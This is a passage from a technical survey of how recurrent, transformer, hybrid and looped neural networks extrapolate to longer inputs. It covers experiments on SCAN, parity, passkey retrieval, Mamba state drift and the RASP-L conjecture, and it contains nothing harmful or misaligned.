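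The second test used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a network must turn into actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". Newman and colleagues varied the length of the longest output in the training data and tested on longer outputs, up to 48 actions. The table gives the median exact-match accuracy over five runs, in per cent. In the rows marked "length given", the researchers fixed the output at the correct length.

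| Network and training | Up to 22 actions | Up to 26 | Up to 30 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, end token | 16 | 61 | 60 | 85 |
| LSTM, end token, length given | 18 | 71 | 80 | 95 |
| LSTM, no end token, length given | 61 | 83 | 90 | 100 |
| Transformer, end token | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Transformer, end token, length given | 53 | 76 | 78 | 97 |
| Transformer, no end token, length given | 58 | 82 | 89 | 100 |

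The two architectures failed for different reasons. When the models were trained on sequences of up to 22 actions, giving the LSTM the right length hardly helped, but removing the end token from training raised its accuracy from 18% to 61%. With the end token, the LSTM's hidden state tended to get stuck once that token became the most likely output, so when the LSTM was forced to continue, it repeated the last action or added irrelevant ones. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 53% when it was given the right length, so most of its apparent failure came from stopping in the wrong place.

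The ranking of the architectures at 22 actions therefore depends on how the experimenters handle stopping. The LSTM leads when each network stops by itself, the transformer leads when both receive the right length, and the two are almost level when they are trained without end tokens. This cut-off also tests new patterns as well as length. About 80% of the test commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which alone needs 24 actions and so never appears in training.

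The effect was much weaker in translation from German to English. Newman and colleagues trained both architectures on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens. Removing the end token changed BLEU on longer sentences by −0.2 to +1.3 points. They suggest that real sentences contain other cues to length, even with the final punctuation removed.

The LSTM still extrapolated slightly better in most of these translation tests. After training on up to 25 tokens, it scored 16.2 on longer sentences, compared with 13.3 for the transformer, although the transformer was slightly ahead within the training range. With the best stopping point chosen for each translation, the scores rose to 20.3 and 17.1, so ending translations too early did not account for the gap. This transformer used an absolute position code, like the one that did worst in Neishi and Yoshinaga's tests.

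### Low prediction error without distant text

Predicting ordinary text is a different test, because the next word usually depends mostly on nearby words. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs on news and Wikipedia articles, then measured how much earlier text the models used by cutting it off at different distances during testing. Keeping only the last 150 tokens for news, or 250 for Wikipedia, raised perplexity by just 1% compared with keeping all the earlier text. Changing the LSTM's size or dropout rate did not noticeably change this range.

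They also found that shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had no effect on the LSTM's predictions, but replacing those words with unrelated text made the predictions worse. The LSTM therefore kept a rough record of which words had appeared, or of the topic, but not of the word order. It could copy words from nearby text, but to copy words from further back it needed an added memory that stored earlier words and their contexts.

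A model can keep a low average error on a text of any length while ignoring most of it. If a model uses only the last 200 tokens, predicting token 10,000 is much the same task as predicting token 201. Errors caused by missing distant information barely affect the average if they are rare. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on a name mentioned far back, and a model that can no longer use the name gives the right word a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9. The average log loss rises by $\ln(900)/1000 \approx 0.007$, which raises a perplexity of 20 to only 20.14. The same model would almost always fail a test that required it to recall the name.

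In the influential paper *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) showed that transformers can keep error low beyond the training window. They trained 247-million-parameter models on 512-token segments of Wikipedia and tested them on longer ones. ALiBi is their own position encoding. The table gives perplexity (lower is better).

| Position code | 512 tokens | 1,012 | 3,512 | 12,512 |
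|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 20.1 | 43.5 | 179.0 | 373.2 |
| Rotary | 20.1 | 21.4 | 35.5 | 69.7 |
| T5 | 19.7 | 18.8 | 22.9 | 64.9 |
| ALiBi | 19.7 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 18.3 |

ALiBi's perplexity even improved on longer inputs, but Press and colleagues found an explanation that doesn't depend on the model using the extra text. They had divided the test text into separate segments, so the first tokens of each segment had little text before them. About 20% of the tokens in a 512-token segment have fewer than 100 tokens before them, compared with 3% in a 3,072-token segment. Longer segments therefore make the average prediction easier, even for a model that never looks back more than 512 tokens.

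To remove this advantage, Press and colleagues moved the test window forward one token at a time, so that each prediction had a full window of earlier text. ALiBi's perplexity was then 17.98 with 512 tokens and 18.30 with 3,072. A model trained on 3,072 tokens reached 16.96 at that length, which suggests that the longer text held useful information that the first model did not use. They conclude that ALiBi might not use more context than it was trained on. It still did far better than the sinusoidal model, whose perplexity rose from 18.35 to 360 in the same test.

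Tests that ask for a particular item show more directly whether a model uses distant text. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) tests whether language models with three billion parameters, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, can find a passkey planted in texts of different lengths. Within the training range, all of them were nearly perfect. At about 2,000 tokens, a transformer with the rotary code found 12% of the passkeys and Mamba found 76%. At 16,000 tokens, the transformer found none and Mamba found 22%. Mamba's average score on a set of more realistic long-text tasks stayed almost constant from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, so a steady average can hide a large drop in retrieval.

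### States that training never reached

Mamba has no position code, so new position values cannot explain its decline. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that recurrent models fail on long text for the same reason that Mamba-2 has trouble with copying, which is that they reach unfamiliar hidden states. Standard training starts every sequence from an all-zero state and runs for a fixed number of tokens, so it covers only the states that the model can reach in that many steps.

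Suppose a memory entry keeps 99.99% of its value at each step and gains 1. It reaches about 1,850 after 2,048 tokens and 5,590 after 8,192. A network trained on 2,048-token sequences would not have been trained on the larger values. In a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested four linear recurrent models: Mamba-1, Mamba-2, gated linear attention and RWKV-v6. When the training contexts were short, perplexity rose sharply beyond the training length, and larger models needed longer training contexts to avoid this. More training could also make the problem worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters, trained on 1,024-token sequences, began to fail on longer ones only after training on more than 7.5 times as much text as a standard rule recommends for its size. Buitrago Ruiz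 and Gu interpret this as overfitting to the states that occur early in a sequence.

They also measured how much the beginning of a text affects a later prediction:

$$
\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = \tfrac12 \sum_{w} \bigl| q(w \mid x_{0:T}) - q(w \mid x_{t:T}) \bigr|
$$

Here $q(w \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $w$ as the next token. The formula compares the prediction from the whole text with the prediction after removing the first $t$ tokens. A value of 0 means that those tokens make no difference, and 1 is the maximum. In ordinary text, very distant tokens should matter little, but for a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model at 8,192 tokens, removing even the earliest tokens changed the prediction greatly. The start of the text was still interfering with the model's handling of recent text, so the model was not simply forgetting it.

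If unfamiliar states cause the failure, starting some training sequences from more realistic states should fix it without training on longer sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried four kinds of starting state on Mamba-2 models that had been trained on 2,048-token sequences. They trained each model for only 100 more steps, about 0.02% of its original training.

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
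|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Failed | Failed |
| Noise matched to the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Failed |
| Final state of an unrelated text | Worked to 32,000 tokens | Worked to 32,000 | Worked to 32,000 |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Worked to 32,000 | Worked to 32,000 | Worked to 32,000 |

The models extrapolated better when their starting states more closely resembled real ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Starting from the final state of an unrelated text worked about as well as starting from that of the preceding text, so the models did not need to learn from longer passages. Training this way for 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, extended the range from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Afterwards, the state still had a large norm, but its distribution no longer shifted much beyond the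 training length, so the large norm alone does not explain the earlier failure to extrapolate.

These results use perplexity, which a model could also keep low by ignoring all but the last 2,048 tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu recognise this and also tested tasks that require more distant text. One was BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning questions in long documents. A Mamba-2 model with 780 million parameters improved substantially after the extra training and still performed reasonably at 256,000 tokens. Like finding a passkey at that length, this task required the model to keep only a few facts.

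They did not test an LSTM, and they left out xLSTM because its update has a different form, though they expect it to behave similarly. The usual way of training older LSTM language models may have given them some protection. Khandelwal and colleagues trained their LSTM with truncated backpropagation, in which each segment of text typically starts from the final state of the previous segment. This is the last method in the table, and their LSTM did not get worse when given unlimited earlier text.

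*Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction* (Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Mamba, but not in the transformer. The networks received small patches of a drawn character in random order and had to reconstruct the image. Each patch came with its coordinates, so longer inputs contained more patches but no new position values. Mamba did best at about twice its training length, then deteriorated sharply at about four times that length and soon did worse than a baseline that always predicted the average patch. The transformer did not deteriorate on inputs much longer than those in training, although the computing resources required for attention limited its tests to shorter sequences than Mamba's.

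Rathjens and colleagues found that Mamba's curves closely resembled those reported by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu. Adding layers improved Mamba's reconstructions but did not extend its range. Changing the state size did not affect the range either. That result is evidence against an earlier proposal that Mamba fails because its state is too large for its training length, so it never learns to forget.

Training length affected how quickly Mamba replaced old information. When the researchers switched to a second image, a model trained on up to 1,024 patches reconstructed only the new image after 8,192 more patches, while a model trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the old one. Giving Mamba the sequence length at the start improved its reconstructions within the training range, presumably because it could then adjust how fast it updated its memory.

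## Networks that combine recurrence and attention

An LSTM is better at keeping a running state and a transformer is better at looking up earlier text, so researchers have tried to build one network that does both. A practical obstacle is that LSTMs are slow to train, because the gates at each token depend on the previous hidden state and the computer has to finish token 499 before starting token 500. A transformer trains much faster on large amounts of text because it processes all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

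### What linear recurrent models give up for speed

Linear recurrent models such as Mamba avoid this bottleneck with a simpler update:

$$
h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)
$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ depend on the current token but not on the state. Two updates in a row therefore merge into a single update of the same form:

$$
A_2(A_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h + (A_2b_1 + b_2)
$$

The computer can merge the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those for tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. Nine rounds give the final state for 500 tokens. An LSTM's updates do not merge like this, because two nonlinear steps do not usually reduce to one step of the same kind.

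Multiplying full matrices takes a lot of computation, so many of these models use a diagonal $A$, which gives each memory entry its own multiplier. In 2024, Merrill and colleagues proved that this choice gives the models the same limits as transformers. A product of diagonal matrices is a set of ordinary products of numbers, which circuits of fixed depth can compute. Mamba therefore belongs to TC⁰, as transformers do, and so does S4, which applies the same matrix at every token. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as is usually conjectured, neither Mamba nor S4 can track five objects through arbitrarily many permutations with a fixed number of layers.

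In experiments on permutations, Merrill and colleagues found that S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences, as transformers did. A linear model with a full matrix that depended on the token needed only one layer, like a plain recurrent network. This linear model can still train in parallel, but the researchers left open whether it is practical for large language models.

### Parity needs a factor of −1

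A linear recurrent model can compute parity with one memory entry, starting from $h_0 = 1$:

$$
h_t = (1 - 2x_t)\,h_{t-1}
$$

A recurrent network can track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s by multiplying its state by −1 for each 1 and by 1 for each 0. If the state starts at 1, the sequence 1 0 1 1 changes it to −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final negative value means that the number of 1s is odd. Mamba's multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot flip the sign.

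Adding a constant at each 1 does not solve the problem. With a multiplier of 0.9 and a constant of 1, a run of 1s moves the state from 0 to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. After 100 tokens, another 1 changes the state by only 0.00003, although the parity still flips. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the state becomes a count, and later layers must tell odd from even at counts that never occurred in training.

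An LSTM's gates also lie between 0 and 1, but they can depend on the previous state. The hand-built parity LSTM described earlier uses this dependence to write a 1 only when its memory holds a 0. A linear model cannot do this, because its multipliers and additions depend only on the token.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems et al., 2024) extended this argument to matrices that are not diagonal. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it does not otherwise change, and a diagonal matrix's eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. At fixed numerical precision, a linear recurrent model can compute parity at every length only if at least one of its matrices has a negative or complex eigenvalue. Counting modulo 3 needs complex eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations and can arise from multiplying several real matrices.

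Their remedy for Mamba replaces each multiplier $s$ with $2s - 1$, which widens the range from 0–1 to −1–1. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, whose matrix is $I - \beta kk^\top$, where $k$ is a vector of length 1 and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. This matrix removes a fraction $\beta$ of the state along the direction $k$. Doubling $\beta$ lets it reverse that part of the state as well. For $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta = 1$, the original and doubled versions are

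$$
I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},
\qquad
I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The original matrix replaces two memory entries with their average, which loses the difference between them. The doubled version swaps them.

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of length 3 to 40 and tested them on lengths 40 to 256. The table gives the best of three runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sLSTM is the part of xLSTM whose gates depend on the previous hidden state.

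| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Mamba, original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Mamba, wider range | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| DeltaNet, wider range | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| sLSTM | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.18 |

With the wider range, both models solved parity, but only DeltaNet came close to solving modular arithmetic, as the theory suggests for a model with non-diagonal matrices. DeltaNet's lead over the sLSTM is less certain, because Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce the perfect score that an earlier study reported for the sLSTM on modular arithmetic without brackets.

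When each token swapped at most two of five objects, DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully with one layer, while the original version with five layers extrapolated only slightly. When each token could be any permutation of the five objects, every model failed even at training lengths. Any such permutation can be made with at most four swaps, and one DeltaNet update can make one swap. Spreading each permutation over four tokens therefore gave the model enough updates, and a five-layer version then extrapolated well to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

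The wider range did not make large-scale training unstable. In language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it slightly worsened prediction of ordinary text. In tests on sequences longer than the 2,048-token training context, it improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematics.

### What stacked diagonal layers fail to learn

A diagonal model can also use complex multipliers, which rotate each memory entry instead of only shrinking it or flipping its sign. To track a sum modulo 5, for instance, the model can rotate an entry by a fifth of a circle for each unit added. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, determined exactly which reversible updates such models can track at fixed precision. One layer can track only updates whose order does not matter, such as modular sums. More layers can handle some updates whose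 order does matter, but no number of layers is enough for all permutations of five objects. Unlike the circuit argument, this proof does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

Two layers are enough to track permutations of three objects. The first layer records whether the number of swaps so far is odd. The second layer rotates among three positions, and the first layer's record determines the direction.

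Training did not find this solution. Shakerinava and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. The table shows the longest tested length at which a one-layer network was more than 90% accurate, using the best of three seeds. "Failed" means the network did not reach this accuracy at length 100 or beyond. AUSSM is the model with complex multipliers.

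| Task | Mamba | Mamba, wider range | AUSSM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Failed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sums modulo 6 | Failed | Failed | 940 | 1,000 |
| Sums modulo 24 | Failed | Failed | 260 | 1,000 |
| Sums modulo 60 | Failed | Failed | 240 | Failed |
| Permutations of three objects | Failed | Failed | Failed | 1,000 |

A two-layer AUSSM still failed on permutations of three objects. When the researchers initialized its weights close to the solution they had worked out by hand, the model learned the task and extrapolated to at least four times the training length. Suitable weights were therefore stable under training but hard to reach from an ordinary initialization.

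The plain recurrent network was not reliable either. It failed on sums modulo 60 and on even permutations of five objects, although the one-layer network in Merrill and colleagues' experiments learned both. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that different settings or longer training might have helped.

### Adding attention for recall

A better update rule does not enlarge the fixed-size state, so hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention layers to improve recall.

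*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that requires a network to track repeated swaps and look up a bit in a long list. A short program stores the list and five variables, each of which holds a position in the list. The program then swaps the variables' values many times, and the network must give the bit at the position held by one of them.

They proved that a hybrid can solve this task with the two kinds of layer in either order. Recurrent layers can track the swaps before attention looks up the bit. Or attention can look up all five bits first, and recurrent layers can then track how the swaps rearrange them. A recurrent model alone runs out of memory as the list grows, and a transformer alone cannot track the swaps at every length if the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is true. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) studies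 similar hybrids that can write out intermediate steps, and it proves what other designs cannot do without relying on such a conjecture.

Small trained models followed the same pattern. Their recurrent layers used Gated DeltaNet, which adds a forget gate to DeltaNet, and allowed negative eigenvalues. The hybrid remained almost perfect at every tested difficulty, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse as the lists and the series of swaps grew. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid scored 57% with 128 swaps, close to the 50% expected from guessing a bit at random. Removing negative eigenvalues did not affect the hybrid's performance on pure lookup.

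### How attention can displace recurrence

A network with both recurrent and attention layers does not necessarily learn to use each for the work it suits. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer–RNN Hybrids* (Phan, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) combined an LSTM with attention in five ways and trained the networks on sequences of keys and values, up to length 25. One task was to add all the values modulo 10, and the other was to recall the value that belonged to a given key. The table shows accuracy when each network trained on only one of the tasks.

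| Network | Sum, length 25 | Sum, 30 | Sum, 100 | Recall, 25 | Recall, 50 | Recall, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| LSTM, then attention | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Attention, then LSTM | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Both side by side | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
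| Both in every block | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Every hybrid kept the transformer's advantage on recall but lost the LSTM's advantage on sums. The result on sums is surprising for hybrids that put attention after the LSTM, because the attention layers could have passed the LSTM's correct running sum through unchanged.

Phan and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut. Attention can combine up to 25 values in parallel and get the right remainder without keeping a running sum. Once the network does this, the training error is close to zero, so the LSTM gets little signal from which to learn the step-by-step rule. On longer sequences, the shortcut fails, and the LSTM has not learned the rule that could replace it. They did not examine what the attention layers computed, so the evidence for this explanation comes from changing the order of training.

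In delayed attention training, Phan and colleagues switched the attention layers off for 1,500 epochs while the LSTM learned, and then trained both together. The hybrids answered both questions correctly on more than 90% of sequences three times as long as the training sequences. Accuracy dropped at length 100, which they attribute to attention becoming less sharp on longer inputs. Recall alone also declined at that length. The comparison with ordinary training does not completely isolate the effect of the delay, because the learning rate dropped after 500 epochs in the ordinary runs but not for the LSTM in the delayed runs.

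Where attention enters a recurrent network also matters. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) trained a three-layer recurrent network on running sums modulo 5, with lengths from 1 to 40. Each layer stored its memory as angles, and each token produced a proposed change to them. The basic network attended only to the current token and the five before it. They then let one layer attend to 40 previous tokens, using either representations that already included the accumulated state or only the proposed changes.

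In the lowest layer, the wide view of accumulated states reduced accuracy at length 80 from 71% to 19%, about the level of chance. The wide view of proposed changes reduced it only to 63%. In the top layer, both versions made the results more consistent. Over seven seeds, the standard deviation fell from 22 points to 8 with attention over changes and to 6 with attention over states, while mean accuracy stayed near 70% or rose slightly. After training, switching off the correction from attention over changes hardly affected the top-layer version, so the correction had mainly helped that network learn. All versions still made many errors at twice the training length, even though they received the correct running sum at every training token.

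Goo and colleagues also cite SWAX, which found that wider attention windows weakened long-term recall in hybrids of xLSTM and attention. Training with shorter windows improved recall, perhaps because the recurrent layers then had to carry distant information.

### Large hybrid language models

Recent large-scale hybrids include Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear from 2025, and Qwen 3.5 and Olmo Hybrid from 2026. According to Merrill and colleagues, the recurrent layers in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 lack the extension to negative eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem implies that those layers alone cannot compute parity at every length.

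Olmo Hybrid allows the closest comparison with a transformer. It has seven billion parameters and shares most of its design and training with Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers and keeps full attention in the rest. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks in long texts.

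| Model and treatment of the rotary code | 4K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, adjusted | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, adjusted | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, removed | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

With the same adjustment to the position code, the hybrid scored 6 points higher than Olmo 3 at 64K tokens. Removing the code from the hybrid raised its score by another 8 points. Merrill and colleagues expected a hybrid to tolerate the removal well because its recurrent layers read the tokens in order and so still carry information about position. They did not include Olmo 3 without its code in this comparison, so it does not show whether the removal helps the hybrid more than it would help a transformer.

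Both models also trained on long texts before these tests, so the scores are evidence that hybrids use long contexts well, but only weak evidence that they extrapolate beyond their training range. The scores also don't measure how well the models track a state over thousands of updates. In the small experiments, that ability was the most at risk when attention and recurrence were trained together.

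### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer adds recurrence differently, by applying the same layers repeatedly while keeping the vectors of all earlier tokens.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* tests networks on a task in which five people each hold a ball of a different colour. The input lists a series of swaps, and the network must output who holds each ball at the end. The looped models made one pass per swap. All the models in the table scored 100% on new examples within the training range of 2 to 10 swaps. The scores are exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

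| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, one layer | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Fixed depth, seven layers | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Looped, four wider layers | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Fixed depth, twelve wider layers | 38.1 | 0.0 |

Every model scored close to zero on 40 to 80 swaps. The one-layer looped model scored 90.6% at around 15 swaps, so a constant error rate per swap would have given about 82% at 30. It actually scored 4.6% on 20 to 40 swaps, which means the repeated computation became less accurate as it went on.

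The looped model's accuracy also depended on the input format. The results above are for inputs with one token per swap and no position code. Adding the sinusoidal code reduced the one-layer model's accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a short sentence, the model needed the position code to learn the training range, and with it scored 0.3% on 11 to 19 swaps. Repeating a layer does not help if the layer has learned a way of finding swaps that works only at familiar positions.

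Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, suggest that looping also affects training. In a toy experiment, a single attention layer stopped improving after it had learned simple patterns, while the same kind of layer repeated three times went on to learn some harder ones. They conjecture that looping changes the shape of the error surface so that training is less likely to stall.

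*PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the middle eight layers of a pretrained language model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters. Its method, progress-aligned recurrence, requires pass number $k$ to give the correct state after the first $k$ moves. After each pass, the model also rescales every token's vector to the size it had after the first pass.

The model was trained on up to 32 swaps of five objects and tested on 512. It gave the full arrangement correctly 95.5% of the time, averaged over six seeds. RLT, an earlier looped transformer, had scored 55.7%. The same pretrained model with a written scratchpad scored 0.8%, which is what random guessing among the 120 arrangements would give.

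Both parts of the method mattered. In a related test, a model trained with the full method on up to 16 moves still worked at 256, the longest length tested. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell halfway to chance at less than 2.2 times the training length. Rescaling may help for the same reason as the training changes that helped Mamba-2 on long texts, since it keeps repeated updates from reaching states that training never covered. When the model trained only on final answers, its range was at most 8 times the training length.

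The correct intermediate states and the number of passes give this network much of the information that an LSTM gets from a running answer at every token. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this help. They trained the model to signal when it had finished, because extra passes quickly spoiled a correct answer. With this signal it scored 92.9% at 512 moves, compared with 93.2% when the researchers set the number of passes. Another version learned without labels for the intermediate states, using its own answers to shortened versions of each problem as the targets for the earlier passes. After further training with stretched position numbers, it was 85% accurate at 16 times the training length when asked about one object.

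Larger models extrapolated less reliably. At 16 times the training length, accuracy averaged over three seeds was 72% with 1.5 billion parameters, 58% with 3 billion and 81% with 7 billion. The best seed reached 100% at every size, so the low averages came from runs that failed to learn a rule that extrapolates.

### Combining tokens in pairs

Pert and colleagues designed the log-depth recurrent unit, which uses a learned rule for combining two vectors instead of making one update per token. The network merges neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merges the results in the same way until one vector remains. Linear recurrent models do much the same in parallel training, but this unit's rule can be nonlinear.

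Combining elements in pairs gives the same answer as combining them step by step only if the rule is associative, meaning that combining $a$ and $b$ first and then $c$ gives the same result as combining $a$ with the combination of $b$ and $c$. Composition of permutations and modular addition are both associative. The network's rule adds two vectors after weighting their entries with learned gates, and its initial weights make it roughly associative.

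Pert and colleagues evaluated the design on 21 regular tasks, training on sequences of length 1 to 40 and testing on lengths 41 to 500. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over three seeds for four of these tasks.

| Task | LSTM | Gated DeltaNet | Transformer, random rotary positions | Log-depth unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 53.4 | 49.9 | 100 |
| Cycle navigation | 60.3 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 100 |
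| Remember the first four symbols | 100 | 18.9 | 58.5 | 100 |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 82.1 | 74.6 | 98.7 | 96.0 |

The log-depth unit scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks. On the other three, which involved brackets nested up to 6, 8 or 12 deep, it scored between 96.0% and 98.5%. Training on longer strings raised these scores to at least 99.9%. Pert and colleagues conclude that the original training strings, of up to 40 symbols, contained too few of the combinations that deep nesting requires.

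Results were weaker on ListOps, where the input is a nested expression, such as the maximum of several numbers, some of which are results of other operations. After training on expressions of up to 40 tokens and three levels of nesting, the log-depth unit scored 65% on expressions of 101 to 200 tokens with the same maximum nesting. The LSTM scored 51% and a transformer with ALiBi 46%. When the test allowed five levels, the scores fell to 42%, 39% and 26%.

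The unit also compresses the whole input into one vector of fixed size, so its recall has the same memory limit as an LSTM's.

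## Predicting which tasks will extrapolate

Several theories try to predict from the task itself, before any training, whether a network will extrapolate to longer inputs. For transformers, the prediction usually depends on whether a few parallel operations solve the task at every length. For recurrent networks, it depends on whether the true rule has the same step-by-step form as the network.

### Short programs in RASP-L

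*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), which compared copying with unique and with repeated tokens, also contains the best-known prediction. Zhou and colleagues define RASP-L, a small programming language for operations that a transformer can carry out easily. RASP-L programs have no loops. They can apply the same operation to every token or, like an attention layer, select the earlier tokens that meet a condition and take the mean, minimum or maximum of their values. They can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but they can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them, because a position code learned on 20 tokens may not support it at 50.

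Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has fully learned its training range will probably extrapolate if three conditions hold:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The task has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails elsewhere.

Checking whether every bit in a string is 1 takes one line:

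```
output = kqv(x, full(x, 0), full(x, 0), equals, default=1)
```

The operation `kqv` imitates attention. Its keys are the input bits, and its queries and values are all 0. A key matches if it equals the query, so the operation selects every 0 read so far. On `1 1 0 1`, it selects the third token and returns that token's value, 0. On `1 1 1 1`, it selects nothing and returns the default, 1. The line doesn't depend on the length of the string.

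Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on this task with 20-bit strings whose last five bits were always 1. A rule that checked only the first 15 bits would have fit the data equally well, but the network was still always right on strings with a 0 among the last five bits. In RASP-L, ignoring those bits would take extra code.

Parity has no such program. Updating a running parity needs a loop, which RASP-L does not have, and counting the ones instead fails on long strings because RASP-L allows only small whole numbers. Ordinary addition has no such program either, because matching up the digits requires arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L restricts.

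### Testing the conjecture

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most common symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeats. Transformers extrapolated on all four. For example, a transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. They found no short program for parity, addition or copying with repeats, and transformers failed to extrapolate on those tasks.

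Seven hand-picked tasks are limited evidence, especially since earlier work had already shown that parity and addition were hard. Changing a task's format is a better test because it makes the conjecture yield new predictions. Parity has a short program if the network writes a scratchpad and each bit carries an index hint. In that format, every run trained on up to 40 bits was perfect at 50 bits. For the task of finding the most common symbol, the team designed a scratchpad that needs a longer program than the plain task. That scratchpad made even the final answers worse.

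They also tested addition with index hints on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the digits reversed, most runs trained on more than 40 digits were perfect. With the digits in the usual order, which needs a much longer program, no run extrapolated until the training data included carries of every length equally often. This fits the third condition, since random sums let a network succeed without handling long carries.

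The conjecture can be hard to apply, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and finding the shortest one is probably intractable. It also doesn't predict how far a network will extrapolate.

Cheng's master's thesis, *Beyond Memorization* (University of Washington, 2025), reports apparent counterexamples. Cheng automatically combined RASP-L operations into 1,382 tasks on bit strings and trained six-layer transformers on 137 of them. The transformers learned the tasks at the training lengths, but their exact-match accuracy on longer strings was close to zero.

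However, these programs turn a whole input into a whole output of the same length, while the conjecture concerns the program that chooses the next token. A task can be much easier in one form than in the other. For example, returning the input unchanged takes about the shortest whole-sequence program possible, but producing that output one token at a time means copying a string of bits, which Zhou and colleagues had already predicted would fail.

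In Cheng's results, extrapolation depended heavily on the output format. The network scored 92% on strings of 91 to 100 symbols when it gave the most common symbol once, but 0% when it had to repeat that symbol once per input token, because it didn't stop at the right place. Fixing the output length raised the score to 90%.

Stopping errors explain only about 13% of the failures, though, and adding unique markers to help the networks keep their place did not fix the rest. All the networks used the same training settings. The thesis also gives the training range inconsistently, first as 21 to 30 tokens and later as up to 20. The thesis is good evidence that a short whole-sequence program is not enough, but it does not refute the conjecture about next-token programs.

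### A guarantee for an ideal learner

Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each context size $n$, the learner receives the correct answers for all inputs up to length $n/2$. It then picks a transformer that reproduces all these answers with nearly the lowest complexity possible. The theorem identifies the tasks on which the chosen transformer is correct up to the full length $n$, once $n$ is large enough.

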